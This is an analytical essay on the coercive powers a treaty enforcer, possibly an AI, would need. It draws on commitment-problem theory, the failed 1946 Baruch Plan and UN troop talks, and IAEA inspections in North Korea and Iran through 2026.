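# What coercive powers a treaty-enforcing AI would need, and who would grant them

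## What a treaty enforcer has to be able to do

Treaties bind states in law, but no police force makes states comply. Inside a country, a person who breaks a contract can expect a court to order payment and bailiffs to collect it. A government that breaks an arms control treaty faces only what other governments decide to do about it, which may be very little. Inspectorates, sanctions and alliances provide some enforcement, and some writers on artificial intelligence now propose using machines to provide more. These include chips that stop working when their owner breaks a rule, software that imposes penalties without waiting for a vote and, in the most extreme case, an AI system that holds the weapons itself. An enforcer, in this sense, is any person, body or AI system whose job is to make the parties keep a treaty.

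### Why a promise is not enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight instead of settling. War destroys things they could have shared, so some settlement should nearly always exist that both prefer to fighting. He attributed the failure to settle partly to secrets and bluffing, and partly to the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but at least one would have reason to break it later, and the other knows this.

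Suppose two rival states have missiles aimed at each other. If both keep them, each gets 0. If both scrap them, each gets 5, from money saved and danger avoided. If one secretly keeps its missiles while the other scraps them, the cheater gets 15 because it can dictate terms, and the disarmed state gets minus 20. Each state therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 15 instead of 5 if its rival disarms, and 0 instead of minus 20 if its rival cheats. So both keep their missiles and get 0, although both would get 5 if they disarmed.

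Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They lack an "effective sheriff". Repeated dealings don't solve the problem either. The threat to stop cooperating next time keeps many people honest in ordinary dealings, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't carry it out, and a conquered state is in much the same position.

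Changes in power over time create another version of the problem. A rising state may sincerely want to promise moderation so that nobody attacks it while it is weak, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Fearon suggests that before 1914, Russian leaders might have wanted to commit themselves not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, but such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains both the rising state and the gunslingers. In his simplest case, war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are dividing, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would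 destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining side prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a United States that acquires a decisive advantage through AI. Rivals who are sure that the advantage is coming, and that Washington would use it to trample them, have a motive to attack first. It seems hard for the United States to make a credible promise of restraint to such rivals, and easier if they are only worried. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* points out that states have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of hard power. But rival powers have never had a global enforcer they could trust.

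Some doubt that AI needs a treaty enforcer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma. The race endangers everyone in it, so a rational state would rather hold back as long as the others do. In the missile example, this amounts to cutting the payoff for successful cheating from 15 to below 5. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would have much trouble with such a situation, since they could settle it by talking. Whether an enforcer is needed therefore depends on the payoffs. A government that expects to control what it builds, and to win by building it, still has a reason to cheat.

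### How large the penalty must be

An enforcer changes the sum by attaching a loss to cheating. The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. As a formula:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss that follows detection, and *G* is the gain from breaking the treaty, openly or in secret. The missile cheat gets 15 instead of 5, so *G* is 10. With an 80% chance of detection, *L* must exceed 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5. At 50% it must exceed 20, and at 20%, 50.

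A penalty of that size makes honesty a government's best choice only if its rival is honest too. A government convinced that the other side was cheating would still keep its missiles, because it would expect to lose about 10 from the penalty but 20 from being helpless. Each party therefore has to believe that the enforcer will also catch the other one.

Reaching 80% is also harder than it sounds. A rational cheat picks the route where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest check, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. If inspectors would notice 95% of secret chip purchases but only 40% of forbidden work inside declared data centres, *p* is 0.4 and the loss has to exceed 25.

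The figure of 12.5 assumes that the cheat keeps its gain even after detection. If the enforcer can take away that gain, which is worth 10, punishment has to supply only the remaining 2.5, but it is still necessary. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that Iklé distinguished measures that only restore the earlier military balance from those that also punish. Iklé expected little from restoration alone, because the cheat sees a bet on the terms "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the missile example, restoration alone leaves the cheat a one in five chance of keeping the 10, an expected profit of 2.

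Somebody also has to carry out the penalty. Iklé expected violators to discourage, circumvent or absorb the response, and he expected injured governments to find other policies more promising than punishing a violation that had already happened. If a violator sees an even chance that nobody will act, the 80% chance of detection becomes a 40% chance of punishment, and the loss needed to deter the violation doubles to 25. Forty years later, Roberts found a similar weakness in treaties with many members, where Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Much of the appeal of an automatic enforcer is that it would remove the doubt about what follows detection, even if it detected violations no better than human inspectors do. Yet *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI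 agreements, does not specify what should happen after a violation is detected.

### A penalty that comes too late

Suppose inspectors find the hidden missiles a week after the rival has scrapped its last one. Whether the enforcer orders a penalty of 13 or 130, the violator can refuse to pay and threaten anyone who tries to collect. Its expected loss is therefore zero, and 0.8 × 0 is less than 10. A late fine may still deter a state that cheats for money, because the money it gains does not enable it to stop the collectors. But when a state cheats to gain military or technological dominance, a penalty that comes after it has become dominant does not deter it.

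A treaty enforcer needs a good chance of detecting a violation before the violator has secured its gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for AI treaties. If inspections produce *m* findings a month on average, and a violator needs to stay hidden for *w* months, it escapes with probability e^(−*mw*). To catch 80% of attempts in time, *mw* must be at least 1.6. If the window is a year, inspectors need one finding every seven or eight months. If technical progress shortens the window to two months, they need one about every five weeks.

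In the model's worked example, a detection chance of roughly 32% is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The model also implies that a state will not join a treaty if the burden of its checks outweighs the benefits of cooperation. Continuous checking would help most. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on tamper-resistant AI hardware, compliance checks close to real time might leave a defector only hours to complete a decisive move.

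### Four levels of enforcement

Enforcers differ in what they can do once they have found a violation. The mildest power is reporting, as when inspectors count the chips in a data centre, find 2,000 missing and tell every party to the treaty. An enforcer that can impose sanctions can freeze the violator's money in a foreign bank, or keep a deposit that the state paid when it joined. Disabling means stopping the forbidden thing from working, for example by withholding a digital permission that the data centre's chips need to run. The strongest power is force. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

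These powers act on different parts of the formula. Reporting provides *p* and leaves *L* to whichever governments read the report. Sanctions provide *L*, but often slowly, and a determined state may choose to bear them. In Roberts's account, Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that they would be viable without military measures to back them. Disabling chips reduces *G* directly, since chips that do not run produce no lead, and it can take effect within the window. Force can do the same to a state that has found a way round the off-switch, but it risks starting the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

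### Blocking and compelling

The power to block lets an enforcer stop a party from doing something, while the power to compel lets it make a party act. *The Art of Commitment*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, draws a closely related distinction between threats that deter and threats that compel, and explains it with two cars. A driver who parks across a road blocks the next car without doing anything further, and the arriving driver has to choose whether to collide. To make the parked driver move, the arriving driver has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash. A demand for action also needs a deadline, a stated amount, and some assurance that a second demand will not follow.

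Blocking therefore looks like the safer power to grant, but the same tool can often be used both to block and to compel. In June 1945 French forces were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Similarly, an enforcer that can switch off a country's AI chips to stop a forbidden project can keep them off until the country changes its trade policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that AI systems able to make credible commitments could support treaties, but could equally be used for extortion and brinkmanship. An enforcer's power is limited to blocking only if something other than its own goodwill, such as a fixed rule for switching the chips back on, prevents it from adding demands.

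### An AI that obeys treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, make a similar-sounding but different proposal, in which states deploy AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a named treaty. Before carrying out an order, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, consider the plausible readings and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk were too high. Two governments using such agents could reassure each other that neither side's software would quietly break the rules without being ordered to, and they might need fewer intrusive inspections.

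The treaty-following agent restricts only its own conduct. If it refuses a minister's request to order forbidden chips, the minister can ask a human official to order them or use an AI system without the restriction. The agent is designed to refuse, but not to report the minister or punish the state. Refusal could still secure much of the compliance the parties want from a treaty about what AI agents themselves may do, such as a ban on using them to automate AI research.

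Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge several obstacles to using treaty-following agents. Each party would have to verify that the other's agents have the agreed configuration and keep it. Governments may prefer agents that lean towards readings that favour them, and a hostile state could plant false evidence of how the parties have applied the treaty. An AI enforcer would face the same difficulties of interpretation, but its misreading of a clause could shut down the data centres of a country that has done nothing wrong, whereas a treaty-following agent's misreading loses its own government an hour's work.

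### Powers on paper and powers in hand

Treaty enforcers differ in what power they hold, who granted it, what happens when a party withdraws its consent, and whether the holder of the power comes to dominate the others.

The treaty text alone is a poor guide to what power an enforcer has. A treaty may authorise an agency to shut down any data centre that breaks the rules. But if the state's own guards control the door and its own engineers hold the passwords, the agency can act only with the help of the government it is acting against, and that government can end the arrangement by refusing. If instead the chips need a fresh signed code every month and only the agency holds the signing key, the state can expel the agency and denounce the treaty, but its chips will still stop working within a month. This control is cryptographic, but control can also be physical, as when a foreign bank holds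 a state's gold. To get such a power back, a government has to seize the key, break the lock or build a replacement.

Fearon thought transfers of this kind might solve the commitment problem, since a rising state that reliably gives up some sources of its new strength also removes the reason to attack it. He illustrated the danger with Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him to stop there and thought he might use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A government considering whether to hand over the keys to its chips or weapons has to ask whether the enforcer, and whoever runs it, would use them to press for more.

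## Two attempts to arm an international authority, 1945 to 1948

The governments that won the Second World War considered two plans for giving an international body the power to coerce states. One would have let the United Nations Security Council call on national troops. The other would have given a new international agency the world's uranium and every plant able to turn it into bomb material. Diplomats and military officers drafted both plans in some detail, but neither body received the power.

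### Troops at the Security Council's call

The UN Charter of 1945 lets the Security Council order military action against a threat to peace, but any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds) can veto a decision to impose sanctions or use force. The Charter's drafters relied on Article 43 to supply the troops. According to the United Nations' *Article 43*, a legal record of what became of the clause, every member undertook to provide forces, assistance and rights of passage, but only under a special agreement that it would later negotiate with the Council and ratify at home.

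In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which consists of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, to work out what the agreements should contain. The committee reported in April 1947. Its members agreed fairly easily on command. The units would remain national, under their own officers and discipline, and their commanders could talk directly to their own governments about anything. The Council would control the units only during an operation, and an officer whose government ordered him to stop would still have had command of his troops.

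The officers could not agree on how large the force should be. The Harvard Crimson printed the American, British and French estimates on the day they came out, 30 June 1947. The Soviet delegation at first declined to give estimates, and its later figures appear in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974).

| Delegation | Ground troops | Aircraft | Main warships |
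|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 divisions (about 300,000 men) | 3,800 | 3 battleships, 6 carriers, 15 cruisers, 84 destroyers |
| France | 16 divisions | 1,275 | 3 battleships, 6 carriers, 9 cruisers, 18–24 destroyers |
| Britain | 8–12 divisions | 1,200 | 2 battleships, 4 carriers, 6 cruisers, 24 destroyers |
| Soviet Union | 125,000 men | 900 | 5–6 cruisers, 24 destroyers |

The Americans wanted a force that could strike quickly anywhere in the world. The Soviet delegation replied that the only real potential aggressor, Germany, was already under Allied control.

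The five powers also disagreed about what each should contribute. Four favoured "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union wanted each to send forces of the same strength and mix, unless the Council made an exception. Equal contributions would have limited every power to what the weakest of the five could supply. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, argued that comparable contributions would give some powers an obvious advantage, and that those powers might use the UN's forces for their own ends.

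The United States, Britain and China proposed a general guarantee that the force could use members' available bases and cross their territory. The Soviet Union would accept only specific agreements for particular cases, with no duty to provide bases. It also wanted units to stay in their own countries between operations and to return home within 30 to 90 days of finishing one. The other four powers accepted "as soon as possible". Gromyko thought that phrase would become a pretext for staying, and that states would use the bases to put political pressure on their hosts. Finland had similar fears when Stalin asked it for islands in 1939.

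Some in Washington, as well as in Moscow, were reluctant to create a strong UN force. In a secret memorandum, *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*, Ridgway (1947), the American army's representative on the committee, recommended that the United States keep its army contingent as small as prestige and practicality allowed. He proposed two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 men. He warned that once the Council had called on them, they could be sent anywhere and would be "beyond our power to employ elsewhere" even if American interests required it. He also worried that a smaller unit might come under a Russian commander who was careless with American lives. In that case, he wrote, public opinion might compel the United States to withdraw its troops, and the operation would collapse.

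France and China wanted a formal right to withdraw their troops for self-defence or in a national emergency, but the other three powers rejected it. Ridgway's memorandum suggests that the right would have made little difference, at least for a power whose troops were essential to the operation.

In *Letter Dated 2 July 1948*, the committee's Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council that his colleagues could go no further until the Council settled the disagreements over principle. The Council never settled them, and no government has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. In a crisis, as Herro describes, the UN has to rely on peacekeepers who remain at their governments' disposal and mostly arrive late.

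Even if the Article 43 force had been completed, it would have done little to solve the commitment problem between the United States and the Soviet Union, because either could have vetoed its use against itself. The five great powers could have used the force to police other states when they all agreed, but controlling the atomic bomb required an arrangement that bound the great powers too.

### An agency that would own the dangerous plants

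In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired its board of consultants, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the bomb. The board's study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*, it found no prospect of security in agreements that merely outlawed atomic weapons and relied on inspection to uphold them.

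The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector visiting a national plant has to work out what its owner intends. If only the Authority may run such plants, the inspector just has to find one that the Authority does not run. Ownership therefore raises *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier formula, without requiring many more inspectors.

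Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the Authority first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its "dominion", with different arrangements for different kinds of deposit. It would manage every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and own the material they produced. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

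Nations could carry out the safer activities under licence from the Authority. These included running research reactors, using radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and to some extent generating power, for which the Authority could lease material treated to make it harder to use in a bomb. Its inspectors would have a right of entry, although Baruch expected much of the inspection to happen while the Authority surveyed mines and issued licences.

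The Authority was also meant to know more about atomic energy than any government. Baruch wanted it to supplement its legal powers with "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". He proposed recruiting staff for their proven competence and, as far as possible, from many countries. In 1946 most people with experience of running atomic plants were American or British, so Soviet leaders would probably have seen an agency that hired on competence as an American one.

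### Punishment without a veto

Baruch's main addition to the consultants' scheme was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties, as "immediate and certain in their execution as possible", for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He suggested that the UN might also punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

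His argument turned on time. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, though, a government that seized one could have a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Everyone would notice the seizure. The danger was that the violator, or an ally with a veto, would hold up the response until the bomb was ready. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later turned the veto round, so that a permanent member could use it to bring sanctions back.)

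But removing the veto would not have provided anyone to carry out a punishment. The Authority would have owned plants in countries whose governments had the soldiers to seize them. Baruch's plan gave it no troops, and the Military Staff Committee was failing to produce any for the Security Council. Under the version that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in December, the Authority would have reported serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. That version added that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. In practice, the penalty for seizing a plant would have been whatever the other powers were prepared to do, including war.

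The United States would give up its weapons only after the control system was "in effective operation" and the punishments were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had as the treaty required, and make sure the Authority had full information on producing atomic energy. Baruch proposed that American knowledge and control pass to the Authority in stages defined by the treaty. He made all of it subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could reject it.

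### The Soviet objections

Five days later Gromyko proposed a different treaty. It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons at once and, according to a later American government summary in the ICAAD archive, required existing stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification. International control could come later. In June 1947 the Soviet government added proposals for a control commission under a separate convention.

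Gromyko explained the Soviet position to the Security Council in February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He called the American plan one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country. He said the plan postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because a vast control system had to be worked out first. Meanwhile, he said, the United States went on making bombs and using them to apply political pressure. He argued that states had already banned the use of poison gas in war, so they could also ban a weapon whose main targets were cities full of civilians.

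He claimed that there was no disagreement about punishment. He agreed that violators should be punished, but by the Security Council under the Charter, which required its five permanent members to be unanimous. Dropping that rule, he argued, would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the likely violators. He accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. His case was weakest on how the Council could punish a permanent member that vetoed its own punishment. He did not explain this, and dismissed the worry as naive.

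His stronger objection was to the Authority itself. According to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, he argued in March 1947 that unlimited control by an international body would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. A body that owned the mines and decided which reactors a country could run would have had power over that country's economy as well as its weapons.

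### The vote, and whether anyone wanted a deal

The commission adopted its report, including the ban on the veto, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan and the veto over punishments the only major point of divergence. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan.

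Historians disagree about whether the plan was a sincere offer or one its sponsors expected Moscow to refuse. Baruch forced the December vote although Gromyko had asked for more time to study the proposals, and he insisted on the clause the Soviet government had most clearly rejected. But the United States was offering to give up a weapon no other country had, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary. Soviet sincerity is no easier to establish. The introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

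A softer clause on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Within about two months of the vote, Gromyko was attacking the very idea of international management, so Kihss looks too optimistic in seeing only one point of divergence. Geib, who studied the talks on UN troops, finds the Soviet attitude understandable given America's postwar power and its ready-made majority in the UN. With that majority against it, the Soviet Union had good reason to keep its veto.

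### Who goes first

The quarrel over the veto reflected a deeper problem that better drafting could not remove, which was who would have to give up what first. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to admit foreign surveyors and inspectors and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs and was making more. If the Senate had then decided that the controls were inadequate, Moscow would have lost its secrecy and its own bomb programme for nothing. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs before any inspectorate had shown that it could find a secret Soviet project. Baruch said that a country would need "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon, and the Soviet Union likewise needed more than words before it gave up its chance of building one.

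The missile example from the previous section shows roughly how much trust this takes. A state gains 5 if both sides disarm and loses 20 if it disarms alone. A government that has to go first should agree only if it thinks the other side is more than 80% likely to follow, since 0.8 × 5 equals 0.2 × 20. Probably few people in Washington or Moscow were that confident in 1946.

Splitting the exchange into stages helps to some extent. With ten equal steps, each step puts only 2 at risk, and a government that has watched its rival complete three has some reason to expect a fourth. Bombs can be scrapped a few at a time, but knowledge is harder to divide, and *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946) counted it as part of the American monopoly. Once the United States had explained how to build a plant, or the Soviet Union had shown inspectors where its secret sites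 were, neither could take the information back.

The Authority also could not have proved itself in advance, because it could have earned a record only by controlling something that mattered. Throughout the trial period, the United States would have been the only state with atomic weapons. Any punishment would have depended heavily on American willingness to act, so the United States would have been the enforcer in practice.

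Delay favoured the Soviet Union, the weaker side. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned during the war that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The United States was offering to trade away an advantage it was going to lose anyway. The Soviet Union could do without the trade if it was prepared to wait, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

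### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

The idea has returned in debates about AI. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024 to promote a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prevent artificial superintelligence. The coalition aims to win over about a dozen people, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon, who might persuade President Trump to propose such a treaty to Xi Jinping. In a fundraising appeal, Guerreschi reports ten member organisations, more than 40 advisers and total funding of $60,000.

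The appeal also names well-known people who have spoken favourably of the Baruch model, but says they are not members. Some of this support is limited. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", which falls well short of endorsing a particular treaty. According to Guerreschi, the coalition's strategy memo concludes that the proposed treaty is likely or highly likely to prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism. This forecast is very confident, given that neither government has agreed to negotiate the treaty.

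Guerreschi promises to learn from the failure of 1946 by using a better method of treaty-making. The appeal details whom to persuade, but not what an AI authority would own or who would act against a government that seized its data centres. Other current proposals for an international AI authority mostly leave force to states. The appeal also doesn't settle the order of steps. If American companies are ahead when the talks begin, China will want them to stop before it opens its data centres to inspectors, and Washington will want inspections to begin first.

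## Reporting only: inspectors and cameras removed in North Korea and Iran

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for an arrangement close to one Oppenheimer's group had rejected, in which states kept their own nuclear plants and international inspectors checked them. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which can measure, film and report but has no troops and cannot shut down a plant. North Korea has expelled the agency's inspectors twice, and Iran has kept them away from its most important sites since June 2025.

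### How the inspections work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. That agreement gives inspectors their right of entry, so the state under inspection grants the enforcer its power.

The government declares its nuclear plants, hands over their designs and keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what they find. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't keep anyone out.

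Suppose inspectors measure 100 cylinders of uranium in March and seal them. If the seals are intact in June, all the uranium is still there. If someone cut the seals in April, the inspectors have to measure everything again, and any missing cylinder could be anywhere in the country. The agency calls an unbroken record like this "continuity of knowledge".

These checks mainly cover what a state has declared. States can choose to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot credibly rule out undeclared material there until Iran resumes.

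When inspectors cannot account for something, the IAEA's director general tells its 35-nation Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States, notes that the agency's Statute then obliges the Board to report the finding to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions if no permanent member vetoes them. The IAEA itself supplies only *p* in the earlier formula.

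### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Less than a year later, the agency used its power to demand a "special inspection" for the first time. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal (International Peace Institute, 2010). It suspended the notice after talks with the United States. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the IAEA monitored the freeze.

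That bargain broke down in late 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the plants. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would remove them itself if the agency did not. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked it not to and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts (IAEA 2002). On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the Yongbyon reactor, and then those on a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By 27 December it had ordered the inspectors to leave (PBS 2002). In January 2003 it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT the next day, arguing that it had suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal with only one day left to run.

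Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new disarmament deal. In September 2008 North Korea made them remove their seals and cameras from the plant that extracts plutonium, although other sites were still monitored (PBS reported the IAEA's confirmation). In April 2009 the UN condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again. A diplomat quoted in International Business Times' *U.N. monitors exit plutonium site on N.Korea's demand* called the expulsion "essentially a replay of 2002". North Korea ended all cooperation on 14 April, the seals and cameras were out of action on 15 April, and the inspectors left on 16 April, according to the IAEA (2009).

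An IAEA account of one of these removals describes about a hundred North Korean officials and staff watching as the equipment came down. The inspectors saved the recordings from all 15 cameras, so they had a good record of activity up to the removal, but they could not see what happened afterward.

North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006 and another device in May 2009, less than six weeks after the second expulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* estimated that the country had enough plutonium for five to eight weapons. Four more tests followed between 2013 and 2017.

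Governments had almost four years' warning between the broken seals and North Korea's first nuclear test. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, and six governments began talks that August, but the Council imposed wide-ranging sanctions only after the test. A military strike would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The IAEA had detected the problem, but the governments that could have acted found the risks of every response too great.

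### Iran before the strikes

Iran cut back international inspections over several years. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, it limited its enrichment of uranium, the process that makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at high levels, in a bomb. It also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that built its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped honoring them altogether.

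In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and how much heavy water and uranium concentrate it had. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that nobody will be able to restore this knowledge. If Iran built a few hundred centrifuges that year and stored them in an unmarked warehouse, inspectors who later visited its declared plants would not find them.

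Inspections under the older safeguards agreement continued. Inspectors entered the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a plant at Natanz on 11 June. Because these visits were recent, the agency could still estimate that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and getting there from 60% takes little further work. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current director general, has said the 60% material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

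### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed for years to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety before Iran acted against them. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

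Grossi replied that a national law creates no obligations for the IAEA and that the safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA 2025). He had a strong legal case, but Iran controlled physical access to the sites.

Inspectors' remaining access depended on what Iran and its partners wanted. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in August and September 2025 because Russia insisted on it under its nuclear agreement with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections elsewhere. The Board passed a resolution in November demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. By February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the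 visits again.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. They did not resume at the bombed sites. Inspectors visited Bushehr at the start of June, then saw no declared site until they returned there on 12 September.

By late 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring under the threat of further American attacks, although it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran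 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme ruled out visits to attacked or threatened sites unless the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran's nuclear chief* (2026)).

The Board took 15 months to move from its finding to a referral because it kept postponing the step to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, judged penalties unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. The UN's earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025, so the Council had less left to threaten.

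### What the warning was worth

Inspectors force a state that wants to cheat to either do so in front of them or expel them. Because inspectors were there, North Korea could not remove its fuel rods in secret and had to let the world know that something had changed.

Expelling inspectors is the strongest evidence of cheating when honest states have little reason to do it. Suppose that, of 1,000 states under inspection, 100 are secretly working on a bomb. If half of the cheats expel their inspectors, and 2% of the honest states do so over an unrelated quarrel, that makes 50 cheats and 18 honest states. A state that expels its inspectors then has about a 74% chance of being a cheat. Now suppose that foreign air forces have bombed all these states' nuclear sites, and that 40% of the honest ones respond by expelling inspectors. That makes 360 honest states and still 50 cheats, so the chance falls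 to about 12%. Iran's refusal is hard to interpret for this reason, since Iran may be hiding uranium from inspectors, from the next air raid, or from both.

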